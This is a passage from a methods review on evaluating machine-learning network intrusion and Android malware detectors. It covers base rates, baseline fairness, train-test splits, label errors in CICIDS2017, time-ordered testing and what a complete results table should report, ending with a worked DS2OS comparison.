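Which of the two models is better depends on the base rate. On the test set, where 55% of examples are attacks, the quantum model raises about 11 fewer false alarms for each additional attack it misses. If both models' error rates stayed the same on a network with 100,000 events a day, 1% of them attacks, the quantum model would raise about 3,500 fewer false alarms a day and miss about three more attacks.

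This comparison lacks the predictions needed for a paired test. A higher decision threshold might also give the random forest a similar trade-off, but a confusion matrix at one threshold can't show this. Comparing whole models can't show that the quantum part caused the difference, either. Showing that would require a baseline with the same design and a conventional component in place of the quantum one.

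### Deep and language-model detectors against tree ensembles

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, combine the votes or scores of many decision trees and are a strong baseline for tabular data. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* compares four tree ensembles with three neural networks on four intrusion datasets. With equal amounts of data, a tree ensemble had the highest F1 on every dataset, 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points above the best neural network. According to the paper, this ranking applies only to the models and settings tested.

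On Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's full 5G test set, XGBoost missed 54 of 147,631 attacks and raised 11 false alarms. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, missed 126 and raised 8. The results table lists both models' scores as 0.99 in every column. Open-Mistral-7B took about ten seconds per flow on a laptop processor, and XGBoost took half a millionth of a second. Open-Mistral-7B is small and was not trained on the task, so its result is weak evidence of what larger or fine-tuned language models can do.

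Atif and Ali fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on flows written as text and compared it with XGBoost in three tests, all with equal numbers of attack and benign flows.

| Test | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same network as in training (UNSW-NB15) | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Different network (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Same network, with attacks altered to look more benign | 0.772 | 0.945 |

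When tested on a different network from the one they were trained on, XGBoost and RoBERTa both detected 87% of the attacks, but XGBoost also flagged 27% of the benign flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. RoBERTa's F1 of 0.658 is lower than the 0.667 a classifier would get by labeling every flow as an attack. When the training and test networks were swapped, both models detected less than 4% of the attacks.

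RoBERTa did best on the third test, in which Atif and Ali moved the numerical features of each attack flow halfway towards the average benign flow. A real attacker might not be able to make those changes, since the researchers altered rows of statistics and not actual traffic. Even so, the test shows that a baseline can outperform another model on one kind of test data and do much worse than it on another.

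Language models have also outperformed conventional classifiers on ordinary test data. Atif and Ali describe a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which a fine-tuned BERT model outperformed the best of more than 50 conventional configurations by an average of five percentage points of weighted accuracy. The result may differ because the model's inputs included packet contents, which are closer to text than flow statistics are.

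The evidence on malware is similarly mixed. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) added standard models to published comparisons. DetectBERT, which uses a language model to read app code, had a published F1 of 0.97, against 0.96 for two earlier detectors. On the same data and split, CatBoost, a tree ensemble, reached 0.98, and a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model both reached 0.97. In a separate test on apps from Google Play, a graph neural network did about as well as a random forest until mid-2019 and better in most of the later test batches. Liu and colleagues attribute its lead to its richer input, which helped when apps changed. The graph network took 20 hours to train, and the random forest took 89 seconds.

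### Detectors without machine learning

The usual baseline without learning is a signature system such as Snort or Suricata. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026), these systems are accurate on known attacks but need frequent updates and cannot detect attacks that nobody has described yet. Most organizations that would buy a learned detector already run such a system, so they need to know how many more attacks the learned detector would find and how many more false alarms it would raise.

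Rules are a weaker baseline for some attacks. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) discusses one such attack, lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised computer to reach others. Intruders often do this with the same remote-control tools that administrators use, so rules that catch them may also flag a lot of legitimate work.

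The test data can make a signature baseline impossible or circular. Snort inspects packets, so researchers can't run it on a dataset that contains only flow statistics. In the Android dataset for DetectBERT, an app counts as malicious if more than two antivirus engines flag it and as benign if none does. Those engines would score very well on this test set because the labels come from their own verdicts.

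### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually spend weeks tuning their own method but run the baselines with default settings, so part of the reported improvement may come from the tuning. Liu and colleagues give an example from a study of Enc+MLP, a neural detector that analysts keep updating by labelling a few new apps each month. With 50 labels a month on one dataset, Enc+MLP had an F1 of 89.4, compared with 77.9 for the study's own boosted-tree baseline and 90.4 for CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees. On a second dataset with 400 labels a month, Enc+MLP led CatBoost by 85.8 to 82.2.

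A comparison can also favour the simpler method. Atif and Ali chose their final features by how well XGBoost performed on the second network, then gave RoBERTa the same features, so XGBoost's 15-point lead on that network is partly a result of the selection. They also trained XGBoost four times but RoBERTa only once because of the cost. A random forest in the same test had F1 scores from 0.57 to 0.76 over four runs, so another RoBERTa run might have scored quite differently.

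Smaller differences in how models are trained matter most for rare classes. In the entropy paper's comparison, the random forest and three other models gave more weight to errors on rare classes during training, but XGBoost did not.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends tuning on validation data, reporting the range of settings and the budget for the search, and repeating runs with different seeds. It is debatable whether an equal budget means equal computing time or an equal number of settings. If Liu and colleagues had given the random forest and the graph neural network equal computing time, the random forest could have tried about 800 settings for each one the network tried. With an equal number of settings, the network would have used about 800 times as much computing time. A paper should state the computing time and the number of settings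 tried for every method.

### Baseline numbers copied from other papers

Rerunning old detectors takes time, so researchers often copy published scores into their tables. A copied score may come from different test data, a different split or different settings, even if the dataset has the same name.

Campos ran a random forest with default settings on a random 70/30 split of UNSW-NB15 and got an F1 of 0.983 for attack versus benign. Elmrabit and colleagues had earlier reported 0.912 for a random forest on the same dataset. On the ten-class task, Campos got 0.872, compared with their 0.695. A new detector with a two-class F1 of 0.95 would beat the earlier baseline but not Campos's. Campos used default settings because earlier papers rarely state theirs, which also makes such gaps hard to explain.

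Copying a baseline score from another paper can also make a new method look worse than it is. On CICIDS2017, the best two-class F1 in Campos's experiments fell from 0.997 to 0.596 when the test data contained only attack campaigns that were absent from the training data. A researcher who reached 0.80 on this stricter split would have a much better detector than Campos's, but it would look worse if compared with the copied 0.997.

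Larroche found that six lateral movement detectors evaluated on the same public logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory each had a different test set. Pikachu's developers, for example, removed randomly chosen users whom the attackers had not compromised. This reduces false alarms, but a defender could not do it, because nobody knows in advance which accounts are safe. For a second dataset, OpTC, three papers report between 7.8 million and 40.6 million flows, each with about 21,700 malicious ones. The share of malicious flows therefore varies about fivefold, and a detector with fixed error rates would have a different precision on each version.

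Rerunning the earlier detector's code solves only part of this problem, because the code may prepare the data in its own way. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that none of five systems shared a procedure for turning raw logs into rows, features and labels. It recommends reporting each system's results twice, once with its own procedure and once with a shared one.

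Researchers who publish their exact training and test split make it easier for others to compare with their method. Liu and colleagues could run new baselines on DetectBERT's main test because its developers had released that split. They could not do so for a second test, in which the training apps were older than the test apps, because the published data did not include its split.

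## What a report must say about its test data

A per-class table can mislead even when its arithmetic is correct, because its numbers depend on what the researchers counted as one example, how they split the data, which classes they changed, where and when they collected each class, and how they assigned the labels.

### The unit counted

A test example can be a packet, a flow, a time window, a host, a user or a file, and one attack can produce a single example or a hundred thousand. Suppose a test contains one flood that produces 9,910 flows and nine break-ins that produce ten flows each. A detector that flags every flow of the flood and nothing else has a recall of 99.1% counted by flow and 10% counted by attack.

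The corrected version of CICIDS2017 in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) is similarly imbalanced. Of its 433,849 attack flows in 14 classes, 95% belong to three classes: port scans, a distributed denial-of-service attack, and a flood from a tool called DoS Hulk.

The software that divides traffic into flows also affects the counts. CICIDS2017 used CICFlowMeter, which ended a flow at the first packet announcing that one side had finished sending. Both sides of a connection send such a packet, so the leftover packets became a second flow with the same label. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. When Engelen and colleagues fixed the program, the number of flows from an attack that guesses file-server passwords fell from 7,934 to 3,984 for the same recorded traffic. Some of the web attacks are undercounted instead, because a few flows carry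 many attempts each. A paper should therefore name the flow software, its version and its timeout, which was 120 seconds for CICIDS2017.

Security teams usually act on a user or a machine rather than a flow. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Decision-forest voting scheme for classification of rare classes in network intrusion detection*, describe a classifier that labels individual proxy logs from more than 500 company networks. Each log records one user's communication with one server. They score the classifier by user, counting a user as infected if any of that user's logs is malicious, because customers mainly want to know how many devices need attention. Averaged over the malware classes, their method had a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 71.3%, compared with 96.9% and 64.4% for a standard majority vote among the same kind of decision trees.

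Scoring by user instead of by log can make a detector look better or worse. If an infected user produces 50 malicious logs and the detector has a 5% chance of detecting each one, it catches that user 92% of the time. If a clean user produces 1,000 logs and the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of benign logs, it flags that user about 10% of the time. Both figures assume independent errors. Brabec and Machlica report only the per-user scores, so readers can't tell how much scoring by user changed the results.

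Researchers can score a classifier by attack only if the labels show which records belong to the same attack, and many datasets don't have such labels. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 datasets on industrial control systems and includes standards for these event-level labels in its research agenda.

### The split between training and test data

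Chakravorty and Elsayed tested six standard models on NSL-KDD in two ways, with the same settings. In one test, they held back a random 30% of the official training file for testing. In the other, they trained on the whole file and tested on the official test file, which includes attack types that the training file lacks.

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, official test set |
|---|---|---|
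| Nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 76.8% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 77.2% |
| Decision tree | 99.8% | 77.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.9% | 78.2% |
| LightGBM | 99.9% | 80.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 80.5% |

On the official test set, the models flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of normal connections but found only 61% to 68% of the attacks. XGBoost, the best of them, missed 4,119 attacks. It found none of the 293 mailbomb attacks (floods of e-mail), 331 snmpguess attacks or 178 snmpgetattack attacks. All three types are absent from the training file.

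Chakravorty and Elsayed attribute the whole drop to the difference between familiar and new attacks, but their results for each attack type suggest a second cause. XGBoost also found none of the 1,231 password-guessing attacks (guess_passwd), although the training file contains 53 of them. These attacks account for 30% of XGBoost's misses, more than the three new types combined. Their share of the records rises from 0.04% in the training file to 5.5% in the test file. A random 30% of the training file would contain about 16 of them among 37,792 records, so a model could miss all 16 and lose only 0.04 percentage points of accuracy.

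Some new attack types are easy to detect. XGBoost found 99% of the attacks from saint, a scanning tool that is absent from the training file, presumably because saint behaves like satan, which has many training examples. A results table should therefore list each class's number of training examples next to its support, with a zero for classes that appear only in the test data.

The random split measures how well a model recognizes more examples of the attacks it was trained on. Operators usually need to know how well it performs when the attacks change, which the official test set measures. But the official score doesn't predict performance on a working network, because the mix of old and new attacks in NSL-KDD comes from a simulation made in the 1990s.

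Differences in test design can also change which model appears best. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes one comparison that ranks random forests (99.9% accuracy) above convolutional and recurrent neural networks (98%), another that ranks deep feed-forward networks first, and a third that ranks recurrent networks first. It attributes the contradiction mainly to evaluation design, because the studies made many different choices that can change a score by more than the gaps between the models. Kampourakis and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 18 studies they examined apply disciplined training and test splits, and that none reports a streaming evaluation, in which the detector processes records in the order they arrive.

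### Dropped, merged and resampled classes

*Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compares the class sizes in papers that use CICIDS2017 with those in the original dataset. Some researchers merged several classes and kept only a sample of the merged class, and others left classes out. Papers that name the same dataset have therefore tested their detectors on different data, so readers can't easily tell which detector is better.

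Excluding classes or testing on a different share of each class does less harm when a paper reports it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) gives the number of flows in each class after cleaning and the number used for testing. The experiments exclude infiltration (36 flows) and Heartbleed (11 flows), an attack that makes a server leak its memory. The test set contains 40,000 of the 1,432,904 benign flows (3%) and 32 of the 104 web attack flows (31%).

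A reader can use these numbers to calculate how the sampling affects precision. The test set has one web attack for every 1,250 benign flows, and the cleaned dataset has one for every 13,800. A detector that found every web attack and flagged 0.1% of the benign flows would have a precision of 44% on the test set and 7% on the whole cleaned dataset.

Removing duplicates can also change the size of a class. The same study deleted exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release of CICIDS2017, which left 7,695 port scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version. Port scans are 37% of all attack flows in their version and 3% in the deduplicated one, so the overall attack recall of a detector that is good at finding port scans depends heavily on the version.

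Researchers often enlarge a rare class by copying its examples or creating synthetic ones. This can help during training because errors on that class then have more influence on the model. Chakravorty and Elsayed did this for DS2OS, but only in the training data. If they had also enlarged the attack class in the test set to the size of the normal class, their tree-based models would have scored much higher without any change to the models.

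| DS2OS test set | Attacks | Normal records | Attack recall | Attack precision | Attack F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3,005 | 104,381 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Attacks multiplied to match | 104,381 | 104,381 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The second row assumes that the models would recognize the synthetic attacks as often as the real ones. They might recognize the synthetic ones more often, because the method that creates them places each one between two real attacks.

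Copying test examples also makes a result look more certain than it is. If a detector finds 9 of 10 attacks, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 60% to 98%. If each attack appears 100 times in the test set, the detector finds 900 of 1,000 and the interval runs from 88% to 92%, although the test still contains only ten different attacks.

The worst mistake is to enlarge the class before splitting the data. Copies of the same attack then end up in both the training and the test set, and a nearest-neighbour model can score perfectly by finding the copy. If the added examples are synthetic, the training set contains points calculated from test attacks. Researchers should therefore split the data first and enlarge the class only in the training set, repeating this in every fold of cross-validation.

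The same rule applies to removing benign examples. Brabec and Machlica discarded most of the benign logs for training but none for testing, because precision depends on the share of benign logs. They argue that the test set must contain every log the classifier would see in production. Their test set had 10.9 million logs, of which 322,000 were related to malware. It covered all the traffic the classifier would handle, which is only the most anomalous 10% because an earlier stage of their system filters out the rest.

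### Where the examples came from

If the benign and malicious examples come from different places, a classifier can learn to recognize the place. The Android experiment by Arp and colleagues, described in the first section, measured this effect. They started with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag come from Chinese stores. Researchers who ignore this difference will collect benign apps mostly from one place and malware mostly from another.

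In the experiment, the benign apps always came from Google Play, and the malware came from either Google Play or Chinese stores. The table also includes precision scores and the results of a second detector, OPSEQS.

| Detector | Source of the malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
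| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

When both classes came from the same source, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, but DREBIN's recall fell by 12 points and OPSEQS's by 15. One of the five features that counted most towards a benign label was the web address play.google.com, which is good evidence that a detector had learned to recognize the store. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to detect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, a paper that doesn't name the source of each class leaves out a factor that changed recall by more than ten points in this experiment.

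Laboratory traffic can have the same fault. *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) describes what Mahoney and Chan found in 2003 in the simulated traffic from which KDD'99 was made. Every malicious packet had a time-to-live value of 126 or 253, and almost every benign packet had 127 or 254, so a rule could find the attacks from this value alone. KDD'99's features don't include the value, but Brugger saw the fault as a reason to distrust the whole dataset and urged researchers to stop using it. In tests with Snort, Brugger still found the traffic useful for measuring recall but thought the false positive results were meaningless.

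### Time order and the share of malware

Malware changes over time, so researchers who mix years at random let a detector train on the future. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. The benign and malicious examples in each test period come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in real use.

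The study set the share of Android malware at about 10%, since estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%. It tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app calls system functions, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives the F1 for malware in ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes the years, and in a test where the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. In the columns with 90% malware, both the training and test data were 90% malware. The last row, which is not from the study, gives the F1 of a program that calls every app malware.

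| | 10% malware, years mixed | 10% malware, in time order | 90% malware, years mixed | 90% malware, in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Every app "malware" | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a realistic share of malware, putting the data in time order cut DREBIN's F1 by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90% malware, the drop almost disappeared, but both detectors then scored about the same as a program that flags everything. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test set with 86% malware.

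Pendlebury and colleagues don't reject cross-validation altogether. It estimates how a detector would do if malware stopped changing, as long as the data obey the rules about matching periods and a realistic share of malware. It can't show how long a detector stays useful. For that they compute the score f for each month and average it over N months, a figure they call the area under time:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

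If the F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the AUT is 0.6. A paper should also print the monthly scores, because the average doesn't show whether the ranking of detectors changed over time. Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN. But DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so a team that retrains its detector every quarter might reasonably prefer it.

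The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Keeping the apps in time order again cut the scores, from 0.85 to 0.47 for DREBIN and from 0.84 to 0.36 for the neural network. DREBIN now scored well above the network, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The reason could be the longer test period, the new sample of apps or the smaller set of features. Scores declined less over time in two further case studies, on Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures don't apply to all malware.

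Breaking a rule can raise or lower a score. In the first study, DREBIN's F1 was 0.77 when the benign apps and the malware came from different periods, compared with 0.58 when all the rules held. In the longer study, the corresponding scores were 0.30 and 0.47. Without the dates of both classes, a reader can't tell whether a published score is too high or too low.

### How the labels were made

CICIDS2017's creators ran the attacks themselves and labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker's and a victim's address during the scheduled time. Engelen and colleagues found that many of the flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. For example, two out of three attempts by an infected computer to connect to the machine that controlled the botnet were refused. They relabelled such flows as "attempted" and counted them as benign in their experiments. Together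 with repairs to the flow software, the relabelling affected more than 20% of the original traffic records.

They then trained a random forest on 75% of each version and tested it on the rest.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (malicious code in web pages) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
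| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 were 0.99 before and after relabeling. The clearest change was in the botnet class, where recall rose from 0.45 to 0.99. The model trained on the old labels had partly learned to recognize failed connections, because packets that reset a connection were a strong sign of the botnet class.

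The scores of the smallest classes are much weaker evidence. The test set holds a quarter of the 27 cross-site scripting flows, or about seven, and the SQL injection score of zero means the model missed all three test flows. Heartbleed has 11 flows in each version, so the rise in its score from 0.77 to 0.93 probably comes from one or two test flows.

Higher scores after the correction also don't mean that the detector improved. The corrected test is easier in one respect, because the model no longer has to recognize failed attempts as attacks. Engelen and colleagues defend the new labels by arguing that a detector judging each flow alone can't know that an empty connection belongs to an attack. But for a detector that judges whole computers, repeated refused connections to the same outside machine would be good evidence of infection, and a team would want the alert. The right label therefore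 depends on whether the detector judges single flows or whole computers.

Correct labels don't fix an attack that was implemented wrongly. DoS Hulk is meant to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but the version used for CICIDS2017 signals the server to close them, so the attack is ineffective. The random forest has an F1 of 0.99 on this class, which makes up 37% of the attack flows in the corrected data, but Engelen and colleagues believe the class can't serve its purpose.

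Later studies found more errors. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), Lanvin and colleagues corrected mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic that remained after Engelen and colleagues' changes. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues found faults in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both CICIDS2017 and its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released corrected data. "CICIDS2017" can therefore refer to several datasets with different class sizes, so a paper has to say which version it used.

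Nobody knows the true labels of data collected outside the laboratory, so researchers rely on other security products for labels. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of AndroZoo, because including them could disadvantage detectors designed for a different cut-off. Arp and colleagues later advised against removing examples with uncertain labels from test data. Apps on which antivirus programs disagree are probably harder to classify than average, and a detector in real use has to judge them too. A report can address both concerns by treating the doubtful apps as a separate group and giving their number and the share that the detector flags.

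Brabec and Machlica kept their unlabelled logs and treated them as benign. They point out that some of their false alarms may be real infections that no blacklist had recorded, which would make the true precision higher than 94.1%. Treating these logs as benign can also inflate measured recall, because an infected user missed by both the blacklists and the classifier doesn't count as a false negative.

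## What published papers report, and what a complete results table contains

Few published papers report enough numbers for a reader to notice that a detector misses a rare class. Four surveys of security research show which numbers papers usually give and which they leave out.

### Surveys of published papers

The largest survey covers industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks and gas pipelines. In *SoK*, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) screened 3,046 search hits and kept 609 papers, published up to 2021, that proposed an intrusion detector.

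| Content of the paper | Papers (of 609) |
|---|---|
| No quantitative score | 157 |
| At least one of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 | 354 |
| All four of these scores | 82 |
| Recall | 265 |
| Recall and precision | 152 |
| Confusion matrix | 59 |
| Confusion matrix and all four scores | 20 |

Only 9.7% of the papers print a confusion matrix. Lamberts and colleagues question why so many papers leave out common scores when their authors must have had the data to compute them. At least 54 of the 265 papers that report recall give no score that uses true negatives, such as accuracy or the false positive rate. Readers can work out what share of normal traffic those detectors would flag only if the paper also gives precision and the class sizes. The average number of scores per paper rose to 3.4 in 2021, compared with 2.5 over the whole period, but extra scores add little if they are all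 variants of accuracy. One person extracted the data from all 609 papers, so the coding is consistent, but no second coder checked it.

Papers at the leading security conferences have similar faults. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from ten years of ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS, chosen to cover a range of security topics. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. The reviewers gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt. They judged unsuitable performance measures to be fully present in a third of the papers and at least partly present in more than half, and the base-rate fallacy to be fully present in 10%. Agreement before discussion was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the sample was small and hand-picked. Even if the papers had been chosen at random, finding a fault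 in ten of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 51%.

Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. Among those who replied, 69% said security papers often use unsuitable measures, and 62% thought this was easy to avoid. Similarly, 77% said the base-rate fallacy was frequent, but only 46% thought it was easy to avoid. People who answer such a survey probably care more about the problem than those who don't, so the whole field may agree less. Still, the replies suggest that difficulty is not the main reason papers use unsuitable measures.

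More recent papers on network intrusion have the same gaps. Parlanti and Catania (2025), in *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed 44 papers from 2020 to 2025 to see how detectors use the timing of events. They included only papers from venues in the upper half of a citation ranking. The papers usually reported recall, F1, accuracy and precision. Few reported false positive or false negative rates, and none reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

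The most serious of these omissions is the false positive rate, because a reader who can't find it or work it out from the class sizes can't compute precision at another base rate. The missing precision-recall area matters less, since researchers disagree about its value. A paper that gives recall doesn't need to report the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. Parlanti and Catania also found that several papers had removed the less frequent attacks from their data, so those papers' scores don't cover the rarest classes.

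Kampourakis and colleagues audited 18 publications on industrial control datasets, 16 surveys and two comparative studies. Fifteen fully cover performance scores, but only two fully cover the choice of a threshold, and eight omit thresholds. Only two report enough for another team to reproduce results. Because most of the 18 are surveys, the audit mainly measures what survey writers pay attention to and is only indirect evidence about the original papers.

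### Guidance for authors

Arp and colleagues decline to give general rules for choosing performance measures because the right choice depends on the application. They ask researchers to consider how people would use the system and to pick measures that help a practitioner judge it. This advice is sensible, but a reviewer can't easily check whether a paper has followed it, and two papers that both follow it may report results that readers can't compare.

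*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a methods guide from August 2026, gives more specific steps for machine-learning experiments, including reporting the full confusion matrix, precision, recall, F1 and a curve over all thresholds. This conflicts less with the position of Arp and colleagues than it seems to, because reporting a confusion matrix doesn't require choosing a particular performance measure.

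The table compares what these two sources and Kampourakis and colleagues recommend.

| Item | Arp and colleagues | The methods guide | Kampourakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts | No specific request | Full confusion matrix | Confusion matrices |
| Small classes | Warn that averages distort them | Covered only by the matrix | Covered only by the matrices |
| Burden of false alarms | Discuss false positives in relation to the base rate | False alarm rate at a realistic base rate | False alarms per unit of time, alarms per attack |
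| Threshold | Set it without the test data | Tune settings on validation data | Set it on validation data and lock it before the test |
| Uncertainty | No specific request | Several seeds, a significance test and an effect size | No specific request |
| Baselines | Simple models and methods without learning | A simple model and, where possible, the system already in use | No specific request |

None of the three sources recommends reporting a confidence interval for the recall of a small class. The repeated training runs that the methods guide recommends don't replace this interval. The sources also don't explicitly recommend reporting support, precision and recall for each class, although readers could calculate them from a full confusion matrix.

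According to the methods guide, machine-learning research on detection has no reporting standard of its own, which is partly why the same defects recur. The guide suggests borrowing TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for medical models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. Rossow and colleagues (2012) wrote related guidelines for malware experiments that cover building a correct dataset, handling harmless programs and describing what the researchers ran. REFORMS is a checklist for studies that use machine learning in any science.

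### What security conferences check

Many leading security conferences now evaluate artifacts, meaning the code, data and instructions behind a paper. Volunteers test them and award badges if the code is available, runs, or reproduces the published results. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this evaluation as optional.

Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI in security. The papers appeared between 2013 and 2022 at the four conferences that Arp and colleagues reviewed. Only 298 of them had artifacts. Olszewski and colleagues ran 46% of these, and 20% of the code they tested produced the published results. Practice may have improved since 2022, but readers of the older papers usually can't obtain missing scores by rerunning the code.

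Successful reruns don't guarantee a good results table, because a program that computes only weighted F1 will only reproduce that score. Heye and colleagues note that artifact evaluation often misses flaws in the method. They built a tool that uses a language model to search a paper's text for the pitfalls listed by Arp and colleagues. It detected seven of the pitfalls with an F1 above 0.92. They tested it on the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had reviewed, so the score for each pitfall depends on very few examples.

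*Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024) calls for tools and libraries that automate the design and debugging of machine-learning models. The results table is also a good candidate for automation, because a short script can produce nearly all of it from a file of true labels and scores.

### The items in a complete table

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend that a paper link each confusion matrix to a named test set, the class definitions, the detector and its threshold, and the data used to choose them. They think that class counts and this background, published next to the false positive rate and recall, would often be enough to make a comparison interpretable, without any new statistical method. With the other parts of a results report added, a complete table for a detector contains:

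1. A caption with the dataset and its version, what counts as one example, how the researchers split the data, and the number of training and test examples in each class.
2. The threshold, and how the researchers chose it.
3. A column or row for a constant answer, and one for the best simple or existing method.
4. The four error counts.
5. Recall and the false positive rate, with confidence intervals.
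6. Precision and F1, with the base rate of the test set.
7. Precision at one or more base rates expected in use, and the number of false alarms per 100,000 benign events.
8. The support and recall of each attack type, or the full matrix if the detector names the types.

### A worked example with two DS2OS models

Chakravorty and Elsayed report enough counts from their DS2OS test to fill most of such a table. The table's caption would give the size of the dataset (357,952 records of traffic between simulated devices and services) and the number of features the models used (five of the original 12). The researchers held back a random 30% of the records for testing, with the same share of attacks as in the training data. The training data contained about 7,000 real attack records as well as the synthetic ones.

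Of the five tree-based models, the table includes the one with the fewest false alarms. All five missed the same number of attacks and raised between 3,915 and 3,945 false alarms. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals, except in the row for precision at a 0.1% base rate, where the range is calculated from the two ends of the interval for the false positive rate.

| | Always "normal" | Tree model | Nearest neighbour |
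|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found, of 3,005 | 0 | 2,904 | 2,177 |
| Attacks missed | 3,005 | 101 | 828 |
| False alarms, of 104,381 normal records | 0 | 3,915 | 17 |
| Normal records left alone | 104,381 | 100,466 | 104,364 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Recall | 0% | 96.6% (95.9–97.2%) | 72.4% (70.8–74.0%) |
| False positive rate | 0% | 3.75% (3.64–3.87%) | 0.016% (0.010–0.026%) |
| Precision in the test (2.8% attacks) | undefined | 42.6% (41.4–43.8%) | 99.2% (98.8–99.5%) |
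| Attack F1 in the test | 0 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | undefined | 2.5% (2.4–2.6%) | 82% (74–88%) |
| False alarms per 100,000 normal records | 0 | 3,751 | 16 |

The two models' precision differs by a factor of about two in the test and more than 30 at a base rate of 0.1%. The nearest-neighbour model's projected precision is the least certain figure in the table because it depends on only 17 false alarms. With 27, near the top of the interval, the projected precision would be about 74%.

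Chakravorty and Elsayed consider the nearest-neighbour model's missed attacks the worse error, because a cryptocurrency-mining program keeps running until someone finds it. Whether they are right depends on the base rate and on how a team handles alerts. In the test, the tree model raises about five extra false alarms for each extra attack it finds. If 0.1% of events are attacks, it raises about 154 for each. At that rate, the tree model is the better choice only if a missed attack does more harm than about 154 false alarms.

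Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day, 100 of them attacks, and a team spends five minutes checking each alert by hand. The tree model would produce about 3,840 alerts a day, 97 of them real, and checking them all would take 320 hours. The nearest-neighbour model would produce about 88 alerts, 72 of them real, and checking them all would take a little over seven hours. The tree model would miss three attacks a day and the nearest-neighbour model 28, but no ordinary team could work through the tree model's alerts.

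The tree model would be better if the response to an alert were automatic and used few resources, such as saving a full copy of the flagged traffic for a week. It could also suit a small site with 1,000 events a day, which would get about 38 alerts a day at the same base rate. One person could check those in just over three hours.

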